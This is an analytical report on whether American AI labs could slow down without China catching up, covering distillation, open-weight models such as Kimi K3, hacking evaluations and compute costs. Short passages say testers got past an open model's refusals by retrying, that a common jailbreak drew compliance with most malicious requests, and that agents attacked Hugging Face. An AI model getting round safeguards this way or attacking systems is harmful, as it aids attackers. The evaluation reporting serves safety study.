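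Customers can move quickly between companies whose models are similar. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei has also written that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June.

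These accounts come from companies that want rules binding their competitors, so they have a reason to emphasise the disadvantages of restraint. There is less independent evidence. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models, with 65 points. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced the delay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

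Staff may even prefer to work for a company that exercises restraint. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says usually makes those companies more interested in adopting the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in telling this story, but companies do compete for researchers, and that competition could push outsiders towards restraint.

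Any business that a slower American company loses would probably go first to another American company. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. The commercial incentive to speed up is therefore greatest for Google, OpenAI and the other leading companies.

### What followers learn from leaders

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers to prompts. It is common and often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI sells tools for it and that Black Forest Labs used it to make smaller versions of its own image generator. Disputes arise when a developer distills a competitor's model without permission, a practice American companies call adversarial distillation.

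Anthropic reported early in 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate. By September, Anthropic was accusing five Chinese companies of collecting over 180 million messages in five months. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, explains their progress.

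The leading laboratories have no better model to copy, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the successful attempts. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Answers from the leaders' models are valuable to followers, who can train on the finished solutions without spending computing resources on all the failed attempts.

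In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This shows that a weak model can learn a lot from a strong one, but a model already close to its teacher has less to gain.

Followers also benefit in other ways. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Leading laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks that models train on, and suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later at a far lower price. Followers can also use efficient methods that the leaders have already proved, hire people who know those methods, or steal secrets.

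Knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several laboratories likewise followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports a source's view that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared in 2022.

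A leader that slows down gives followers less to imitate and no new proof of what is possible. Amodei accepts part of this argument when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### How much of the gap is borrowed

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this gap does not show what would happen if American companies slowed, because that depends on how much of China's capability comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and how much comes from the United States.

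IFP has made the most detailed estimate, which ChinaTalk summarised in December 2026. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even including what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. From limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments, IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, half the lead.

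The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch AI measured, which supports the estimate. But other explanations would produce the same gap. Chinese laboratories might use their compute more efficiently, or 16 times the compute might be worth less than 13 months. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years, compared with about 11 months at IFP's rate.

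ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese efficiency explains much. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with less to find better methods faster, and useful Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too. It thinks the American contribution is probably larger than 6.5 months, because that figure covers only distillation. It also adds about two months when estimating the true American lead, since American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

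*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by contrast, argues that answers from frontier models give a new model an excellent start in reasoning but are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. China also has a great deal of talent. Judging by papers at one leading conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many of them work outside China.

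Saif Khan told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, but this is not independent confirmation, because he has co-written IFP's work on pacing. Chinese companies do not publish what they train on, so estimates of how much of their progress is borrowed remain rough. American models have plausibly contributed several months of progress, but the evidence is too weak to show whether the figure is three months or nine.

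### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk uses these figures to compare two policies. Under the first, the government limits the inputs to American companies' AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. According to ChinaTalk, the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability requires several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute would set American companies back less than people might expect.

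In IFP's numbers, a 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so a lead of 13 months implies that each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table shows the lead in months if American compute were cut and Chinese compute stayed the same.

| American compute compared with Chinese | Lead before distillation | If distillation recovers half | If distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
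| 16 times | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 times | 9.75 | about 4.9 | about 3.3 |
| 4 times | 6.5 | about 3.3 | 0 |

Halving American compute still leaves the United States ahead in both cases. Cutting it by three quarters removes the lead if distillation always advances followers by 6.5 months. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because followers learn less from a model that is only slightly better than their own.

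Limits on automated research could slow a laboratory much more than limits on compute. The Straits Times reported that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI as they would have without it. If a rule removed all of that help, Anthropic's progress would slow by almost half, while Chinese laboratories could keep automating their own research. A short waiting period would remove only some of the help.

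Under ChinaTalk's other policy, American companies keep building at the same speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it immediately, and Chinese laboratories match it seven months later, in August. If the company waits until July to release it, Chinese laboratories cannot learn from it before then. On IFP's figures, they would need until about the following February to match it with no American help. They could still learn from older American models, so they would probably match it between August and February.

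The true gap would therefore stay at seven months or widen to as much as thirteen, but customers would not get the American model until July, so to them the Chinese one would seem only one to seven months behind. A release delay can protect the leader's technical position while making its products look less special. It does not slow the growth of capability inside the company, so ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing.

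Anthropic has postponed pretraining and held back releases, but ChinaTalk's scenarios assume that American companies slow down together. Anthropic's restraint alone does little to slow Chinese laboratories while they can still learn from equally good models released by OpenAI or Google.

### Can the leaders stop distillation?

American companies are also trying to keep their models' answers out of competitors' training data. The Institute for Progress recommends that Congress and several federal agencies help them. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models recognise as distillation and refuse. It says early evidence suggests that its measures have reduced the data collected by 90 to 99 per cent, though they may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its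 own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

Even a 90 per cent reduction may leave a useful amount of data. Of the 180 million messages Anthropic reported in September, about 18 million would remain, slightly more than the company counted in its earlier disclosure. A 99 per cent reduction would leave 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. But these messages may be less useful without the reasoning behind them, and a frontier model needs far more data than a small one.

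Chinese developers can also work around the defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who provide access to Claude through servers abroad, some of whom sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

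Coding is especially hard to protect. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the files it edits and the tests it runs are visible, often on the developer's own machine. A competitor can collect those steps, check the code by running it, and do further reinforcement learning without seeing any hidden reasoning. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report, and its exchanges focused on this kind of work. The defences are weakest for coding, which a slowdown most needs to protect because it is the skill most useful for building better AI.

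The gap may nevertheless be growing. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Chinese models, which one estimate had put three to six months behind in September, could fall as much as nine months behind. The United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies during the same period, so it is unclear how much the defences against distillation contributed to any widening.

If measures to stop distillation do work, American companies will have a longer lead but less influence over how fast their followers move. A Chinese laboratory that cannot copy American models has to rely on its own research, which will continue even if American companies slow down. Similarly, Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may regret cutting off their rivals, because Chinese researchers already doubt that they should rely on distillation.

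ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has already banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One report said its founder, Zhang Yiming, ordered the ban to avoid trouble with the White House. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could narrow the gap with the leaders but would make it hard to overtake them.

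## Open-weight models as outside supply that cannot be recalled

Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying its models, released the weights of its best model, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so they fit on an external hard drive. A laboratory founded next year can download them and build on K3 without repeating the work that produced it.

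A single upload of an open-weight model can supply every later entrant, because running the model leaves its parameters unchanged and another copy costs almost nothing. Oil, by contrast, is used up when buyers burn it. The closest parallel among the earlier cases is the American tin stockpile, but each sale from it left less tin to sell.

Low oil prices stopped many shale companies from drilling new wells in 2015, but a low price would not remove a model that people have already downloaded. Moonshot's K3 would stay in circulation even if the company went bankrupt or regretted the release.

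According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban customers, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

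A release is also a limited source of supply. K3 will not improve unless somebody trains it further, and running a model of its size takes a lot of hardware. A release therefore raises the minimum capability available to outsiders without advancing the frontier. How much it weakens restraint depends partly on how far that minimum is below the frontier.

### How far open models trail

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points behind the leading model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI calculated the lag in months by finding, for each day, the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

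The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This test is lenient because a model that is probably weaker can still pass, and noisier scores make the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher than the leader's, the lag grew from four months to six.

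Epoch AI thinks even this may be too short. Companies with closed models do not always release their best ones, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of test and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap for Chinese models, because testers often use other companies' servers, which may run a degraded version of the model.

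These figures are separate from the seven-month average gap between Chinese and American models, because some open models are American, such as Meta's Llama 2, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers hacking ability only. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model five months older. In a longer test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model of about the same age that was not the leader even in its day, so the range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

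AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have gained ground in hacking. AISI considers the network attack weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such tests and the simulated network has no defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so they may be slightly stronger than they appeared.

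All of these methods are backward-looking, because they identify the older closed model that an open one matches today. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to reach that. AISI similarly warns that its results do not show when open models will repeat the unusually large advances in hacking that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

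Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two newer figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro is eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Source and date | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
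| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI, 2026 | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model | 6–7 months |

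The October figure does not show that the gap in hacking has widened again since AISI's test, because the two organisations used different tasks and different open models. Together, the 2026 estimates suggest a lag of roughly four to eight months, with the lower end coming from the more lenient methods.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot first offered K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on its own service on 16 July. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that K3 usually matched or trailed the best American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the standard benchmarks. But he also found it brittle and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to those tests.

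*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the British and American institutes' joint tests of K3's hacking ability, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds some of the detailed scores. The first two rows of the table come from 41 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The third row comes from the simulated network attack.

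| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the Chrome tasks | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

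The Decoder suggests that K3 is weaker at hacking than its general scores would imply because Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. Moonshot has not published its training data, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, safeguards on a closed model also limit what models trained on its answers can do.

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, but ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker without special access may therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. Older capabilities can still be dangerous. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack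 cost about $1,000.

### Who earns money from a free model

In the earlier mining example, the $500 million cost of opening a mine kept a second company out. Releasing a model's weights removes a similar barrier for anyone who only wants to sell access to the model, because the developer has already paid for the training.

Suppose a developer charges $15 for a million tokens (the word fragments by which companies measure AI use) and spends $5 to produce them. The other $10 goes towards the cost of training. If five hosting companies offer the same model, one can win customers by charging $14, and another can respond by charging $13. The price keeps falling until it is near $5. The hosts can still cover their costs at that price, but the developer no longer recovers its training costs.

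*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, attributes much of the popularity of Chinese models to this competition. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro around September, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost an average of $6.12 and Opus 4.6 an average of $15.17 on the tasks that both always solved.

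Moonshot AI tried to avoid being undercut when it licensed *Kimi-K3*. Companies can run the model internally for free, but a business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to get a share of the hosts' revenue.

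In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of its release. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. One day's prices are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a licence that discourages undercutting. K3's output price is only a quarter lower than Opus 5.5's, so it puts less pressure on American prices than DeepSeek does.

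A company that holds back a model gives up revenue, which it can afford only if customers pay well above running cost for its other models. Customers have less reason to pay that premium once an open model can do the same work. Suppose an open model will match a new closed one about 17 weeks after the closed model is finished. A company that releases its model immediately has 17 weeks without a free equivalent. Waiting six weeks cuts that to 11, a loss of more than a third. The loss is smaller if open developers learn mainly by copying the released model, because the delay then holds them back as well.

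Some evidence suggests that customers are switching. Chinese laboratories handled more than 45 per cent of weekly tokens on OpenRouter by April 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute. Their share of spending is smaller, at about 14 per cent if the other models cost five times as much per token, as Opus 5.5 does compared with V4 Pro. OpenRouter's figures also exclude customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

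Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had pushed Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. That revenue had kept growing while open models improved, so open models have not yet stopped customers from paying for the best closed ones. But open models may have kept prices below what Anthropic could otherwise have charged.

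Low prices also hurt the companies that release weights. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* argued that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models proprietary. Moonshot then released K3's weights, so the trend is not uniform, but K3's licence also shows Moonshot's need for income. Moonshot had reasons to stay open, since its first Kimi model was closed and attracted few users, according to Interconnected. It also had so little compute when K3 came out that it had to pause new sign-ups, and open weights let other companies meet demand that it cannot. If open developers earn too little, they may release fewer models, although those already in circulation will remain.

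### The dispute over releases

K3 alarmed both Washington and Silicon Valley. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models, and some officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open weights. On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. It soon had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land. Led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, they urged the government not to restrict open-weight models, and claimed that these models make AI safer and help defend against hackers.

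Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so cheap models are good for its business. Google and OpenAI mainly sell access to closed models, so they had less obvious reasons to sign, and both initially stayed out. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined. Critics, including David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business.

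Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He conceded that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but said it would do little about the people he worries about, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily favour defenders.

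Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* lists three policies Amodei wants instead. The first two, tighter controls on chips going to authoritarian governments and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, would slow the outsiders' progress towards a dangerous model. The third is mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If a failed test blocked publication, this would amount to a ban on some releases. It could work for American developers, but a Chinese company could still publish a model that would fail, unless Beijing required a similar test.

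Clark shares Amodei's worry about control. He argues that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies whose services governments can influence, for example by requiring identity checks, and that this assumption no longer holds once a powerful model is released openly. Both men have a commercial interest in closed models, but AISI, which does not sell models, also describes the risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

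Others want developers to keep dangerous capabilities closed. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, he says, while a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

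Delangue cites the July attack on his own company, Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards on leading closed models blocked his staff's requests for help in analysing the attack, so they finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. The case shows that refusals can hinder defenders, but a closed developer could fix that by giving trusted defenders fuller access. Papadatos's argument is stronger for capabilities that let an attacker succeed before anyone has time to respond.

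Open weights have other benefits that are harder to replace. Some safety research needs a model's parameters, for instance to study its internal workings, and one of AISI's teams relies on open models for this. Hospitals and governments can run an open model without sending private data to its developer, and can keep using the same version for years because nobody can withdraw it.

American laboratories have asked Congress for antitrust protection so that they can cooperate on security threats, including theft and distillation. Under a Manhattan Institute proposal, companies that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Developers could then plan around American models instead of Chinese ones, which CAISI found much easier to manipulate. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure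 model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

Better safeguards would protect businesses whose customers try to misuse their chatbots, but they would do little against someone who downloads the weights and removes the safeguards. The proposal also fits poorly with a slowdown. It calls for releases strong enough to beat Chinese open models, so each release would raise the minimum capability available to every outsider. It acknowledges that there may be little room between models too weak to compete and models too dangerous to publish. That room would shrink in a slowdown, when the best closed models were improving slowly and Chinese open models were catching up.

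A ban on Chinese models may be hard to enforce in court. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, has argued that judges might treat downloading weights as a transfer of information that sanctions law exempts. K3's licence weakens that defence because it requires American hosts to have a contract with Moonshot, and the government has clearer powers to block contracts with foreign companies. A ban would be harder to enforce against companies that run K3 only for their own use, because they need no contract.

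So far the US government has restricted its own purchases more than private ones. In October it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems, Global Times reported, citing a Department of Energy notice. Amazon began offering GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers the same month, Zhipu told the newspaper.

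## Computing power and capital as barriers to entry in AI

A cloud customer can rent GLM-5.3 within minutes, but the model trails the best American models by several months. A laboratory that wants to match those models has to train its own, and the largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.

### What a frontier model costs to train

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. OpenAI has not published that number for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put it at about 2 × 10²⁶, or 200 trillion trillion.

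An H100, one of Nvidia's widely used AI chips, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and over a long training run it might average 40 per cent of that. At that rate, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 64,000 of them for 90 days. Including its share of the power for servers and cooling, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the cluster would use about 90 megawatts, roughly what 75,000 American homes use.

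The largest runs have since grown. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that training compute for the largest runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. If that pace continued, a leading run at the end of 2026 would take nearly 13 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. Better chips offset some of the cost, since computing power per dollar improves by about 1.3 times a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The table assumes that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent in 2025, or $40,000 to buy with its server and network.

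| | GPT-4.5 (early 2025) | A run on the old trend (end of 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | about 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| H100s, or their equivalent, for 90 days | about 64,000 | about 800,000 |
| Cost of renting them | about $280 million | about $2.2 billion |
| Cost of buying the cluster | about $2.6 billion | about $20 billion |

The right-hand column extends a trend that developers may no longer follow, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. It also excludes experiments, failed runs, staff and the chips used to serve customers. Under the same assumptions, compute quadruples each year while its price falls only slowly, so a company must triple its spending every year to stay at the front.

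Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in 2026, so the company could pay for a $20 billion cluster with about four months' sales if it had no other costs. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits. Most leading Chinese AI companies earn too little to buy such a cluster without large outside investors.

A computing cluster is easier to finance than a mine, because an owner whose model fails can rent out the chips, but the owner can't recover the money spent on the training run. The sunk cost of one attempt to build a frontier model is therefore closer to $2 billion than to $20 billion. A newcomer with rich backers could afford that, though getting the chips may be harder than raising the money.

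### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI laboratories use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, along with those of most of Nvidia's competitors. Google designs its own AI chips instead of relying on Nvidia, but TSMC makes those too. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside each processor, and joining the memory to the processor requires specialised packaging plants.

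New factories take years to build, so a shortage at any one of these stages limits everyone's supply for years, no matter how much buyers offer to pay. The concentration also lets governments control who gets chips by regulating a few suppliers. Oil has no equivalent, and the American government could not have stopped Norway from drilling by refusing to license one kind of machine.

### Why a second laboratory pays less

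In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a model that could classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues also report that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that.

Cheaper chips explain only part of such falls. Developers also prepare better training data and find methods that need fewer operations. A follower can also distil the leader's model. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fiftieth of the figure for GPT-4.5.

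The leading laboratory pays for discoveries that others then adopt. Researchers at the University of Chicago report in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest algorithmic advances could not simply be scaled up from small versions. Developing and testing them took a lot of compute. A laboratory with few chips can therefore adopt an advance more easily than it can develop one.

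Under Stigler's definition, there is no barrier to entry for last year's AI capabilities, since a newcomer pays less for them than the leader did. The barrier applies to the newest capabilities, and it shifts as newer ones are developed.

### How fast the cost falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of 20, largely because they measure different things.

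A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI produced the usual estimate that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 each year. The study covers models from 2012 to 2023 and leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, including reinforcement learning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put AI models on one scale of capability even when the models had not taken the same tests. They assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, and attribute whatever compute does not explain to better algorithms. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 6-fold a year, with a range of 1 to 50, which is faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The range is wide partly because they estimated the effect of compute from only 12 models, all from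 Meta's Llama series. They also tried to exclude distilled models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates how quickly the compute a follower needs to match earlier models falls. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, the post tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach it, and how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60-fold. The post includes distilled models because followers do learn from other developers' models.

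The results at different scores ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000 times, which is a good reason to distrust any single number. A critic in the comments argued that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute were driving the result. When the post's author removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell only to 44. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the method exaggerated progress, because developers tune newer models to the tests. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, which saves training compute but makes each use more expensive. In one of MIRI's own comparisons, a small Alibaba model beat a predecessor trained with ten times the compute, but it was more expensive to run.

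MIRI's best guess for the following year was a 20-fold reduction in the compute needed to catch up, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure lay between 2 and 200. The critic's forecast implied about 13, so both considered a 3-fold reduction too low. The post predicted that by September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's index score of about 65 with a twentieth of its compute. The index has evidently changed, since the best closed model in June 2026 scored only 60, so the prediction is hard to check.

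Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of this kind by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. That would help followers, since they can buy data or distil it from a stronger model, whereas a leader can keep its algorithms secret.

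### One sixteenth of the compute

If a laboratory has one sixteenth of the leader's compute, as the Institute for Progress estimates for the Chinese ones, and never adds any, it can match the leader's present model once efficiency has improved sixteenfold. The time this takes, in years, is

ln(16) / ln(yearly gain)

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time to match the leader's present model |
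|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | pretraining compute for equal performance | 3 times | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | capability not explained by compute | 6 times | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, median | least compute needed to reach a given score | 16 times | 1 year |
| MIRI, best guess | the same, allowing for other evidence | 20 times | 11 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | least compute needed to reach a given score | 60 times | 8 months |

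A laboratory that replaced its chips annually on a fixed budget would gain another factor of 1.3 each year. That would shorten the slowest case from 2.5 years to about two and make little difference to the fastest.

The seven-month average lag of Chinese models is shorter than any of these times. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the compute would need its efficiency to grow more than 100-fold a year to catch up that quickly through efficiency alone. Chinese laboratories have also been adding chips, and American ones divide theirs among many models and customers, so the compute gap in any single training run is probably smaller than 16 to 1. The Institute for Progress expected a lead of 13 months before accounting for distillation, which implies that efficiency and compute together grow about 13-fold a year. Tripling efficiency and quadrupling the compute in each run every year would give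 about the same growth.

### The leader gains too

These catch-up times are for matching the leader's current model. Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a given capability the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which everyone can get a better model for the same budget.

If efficiency improves 16-fold in a year, a follower with 1 unit of compute can do what a leader with 16 units could do a year earlier. The leader can now do what would have taken 256 units, so the follower is as far behind as before. If the leader also buys more chips, the gap grows, and Pilz and colleagues note that large investors have historically increased their spending much faster than small ones. Leaders also make discoveries that they do not share.

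The argument assumes that the leader keeps using each improvement. A leader that stops training gives up the performance effect, while the access effect continues for everyone else. A leader that limits only its compute still gains from better algorithms.

Pilz and colleagues describe cases in which the follower catches up anyway because performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute could give a leader little advantage after that. Misuse can have a similar ceiling. A criminal who wants to break into a small company's network needs only a good enough model, and a better model protects the company only if somebody uses it for defence. Pilz and colleagues therefore propose that leaders build defences before a dangerous capability spreads. They add that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack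 may be so much easier than defence that a stronger model does not help enough.

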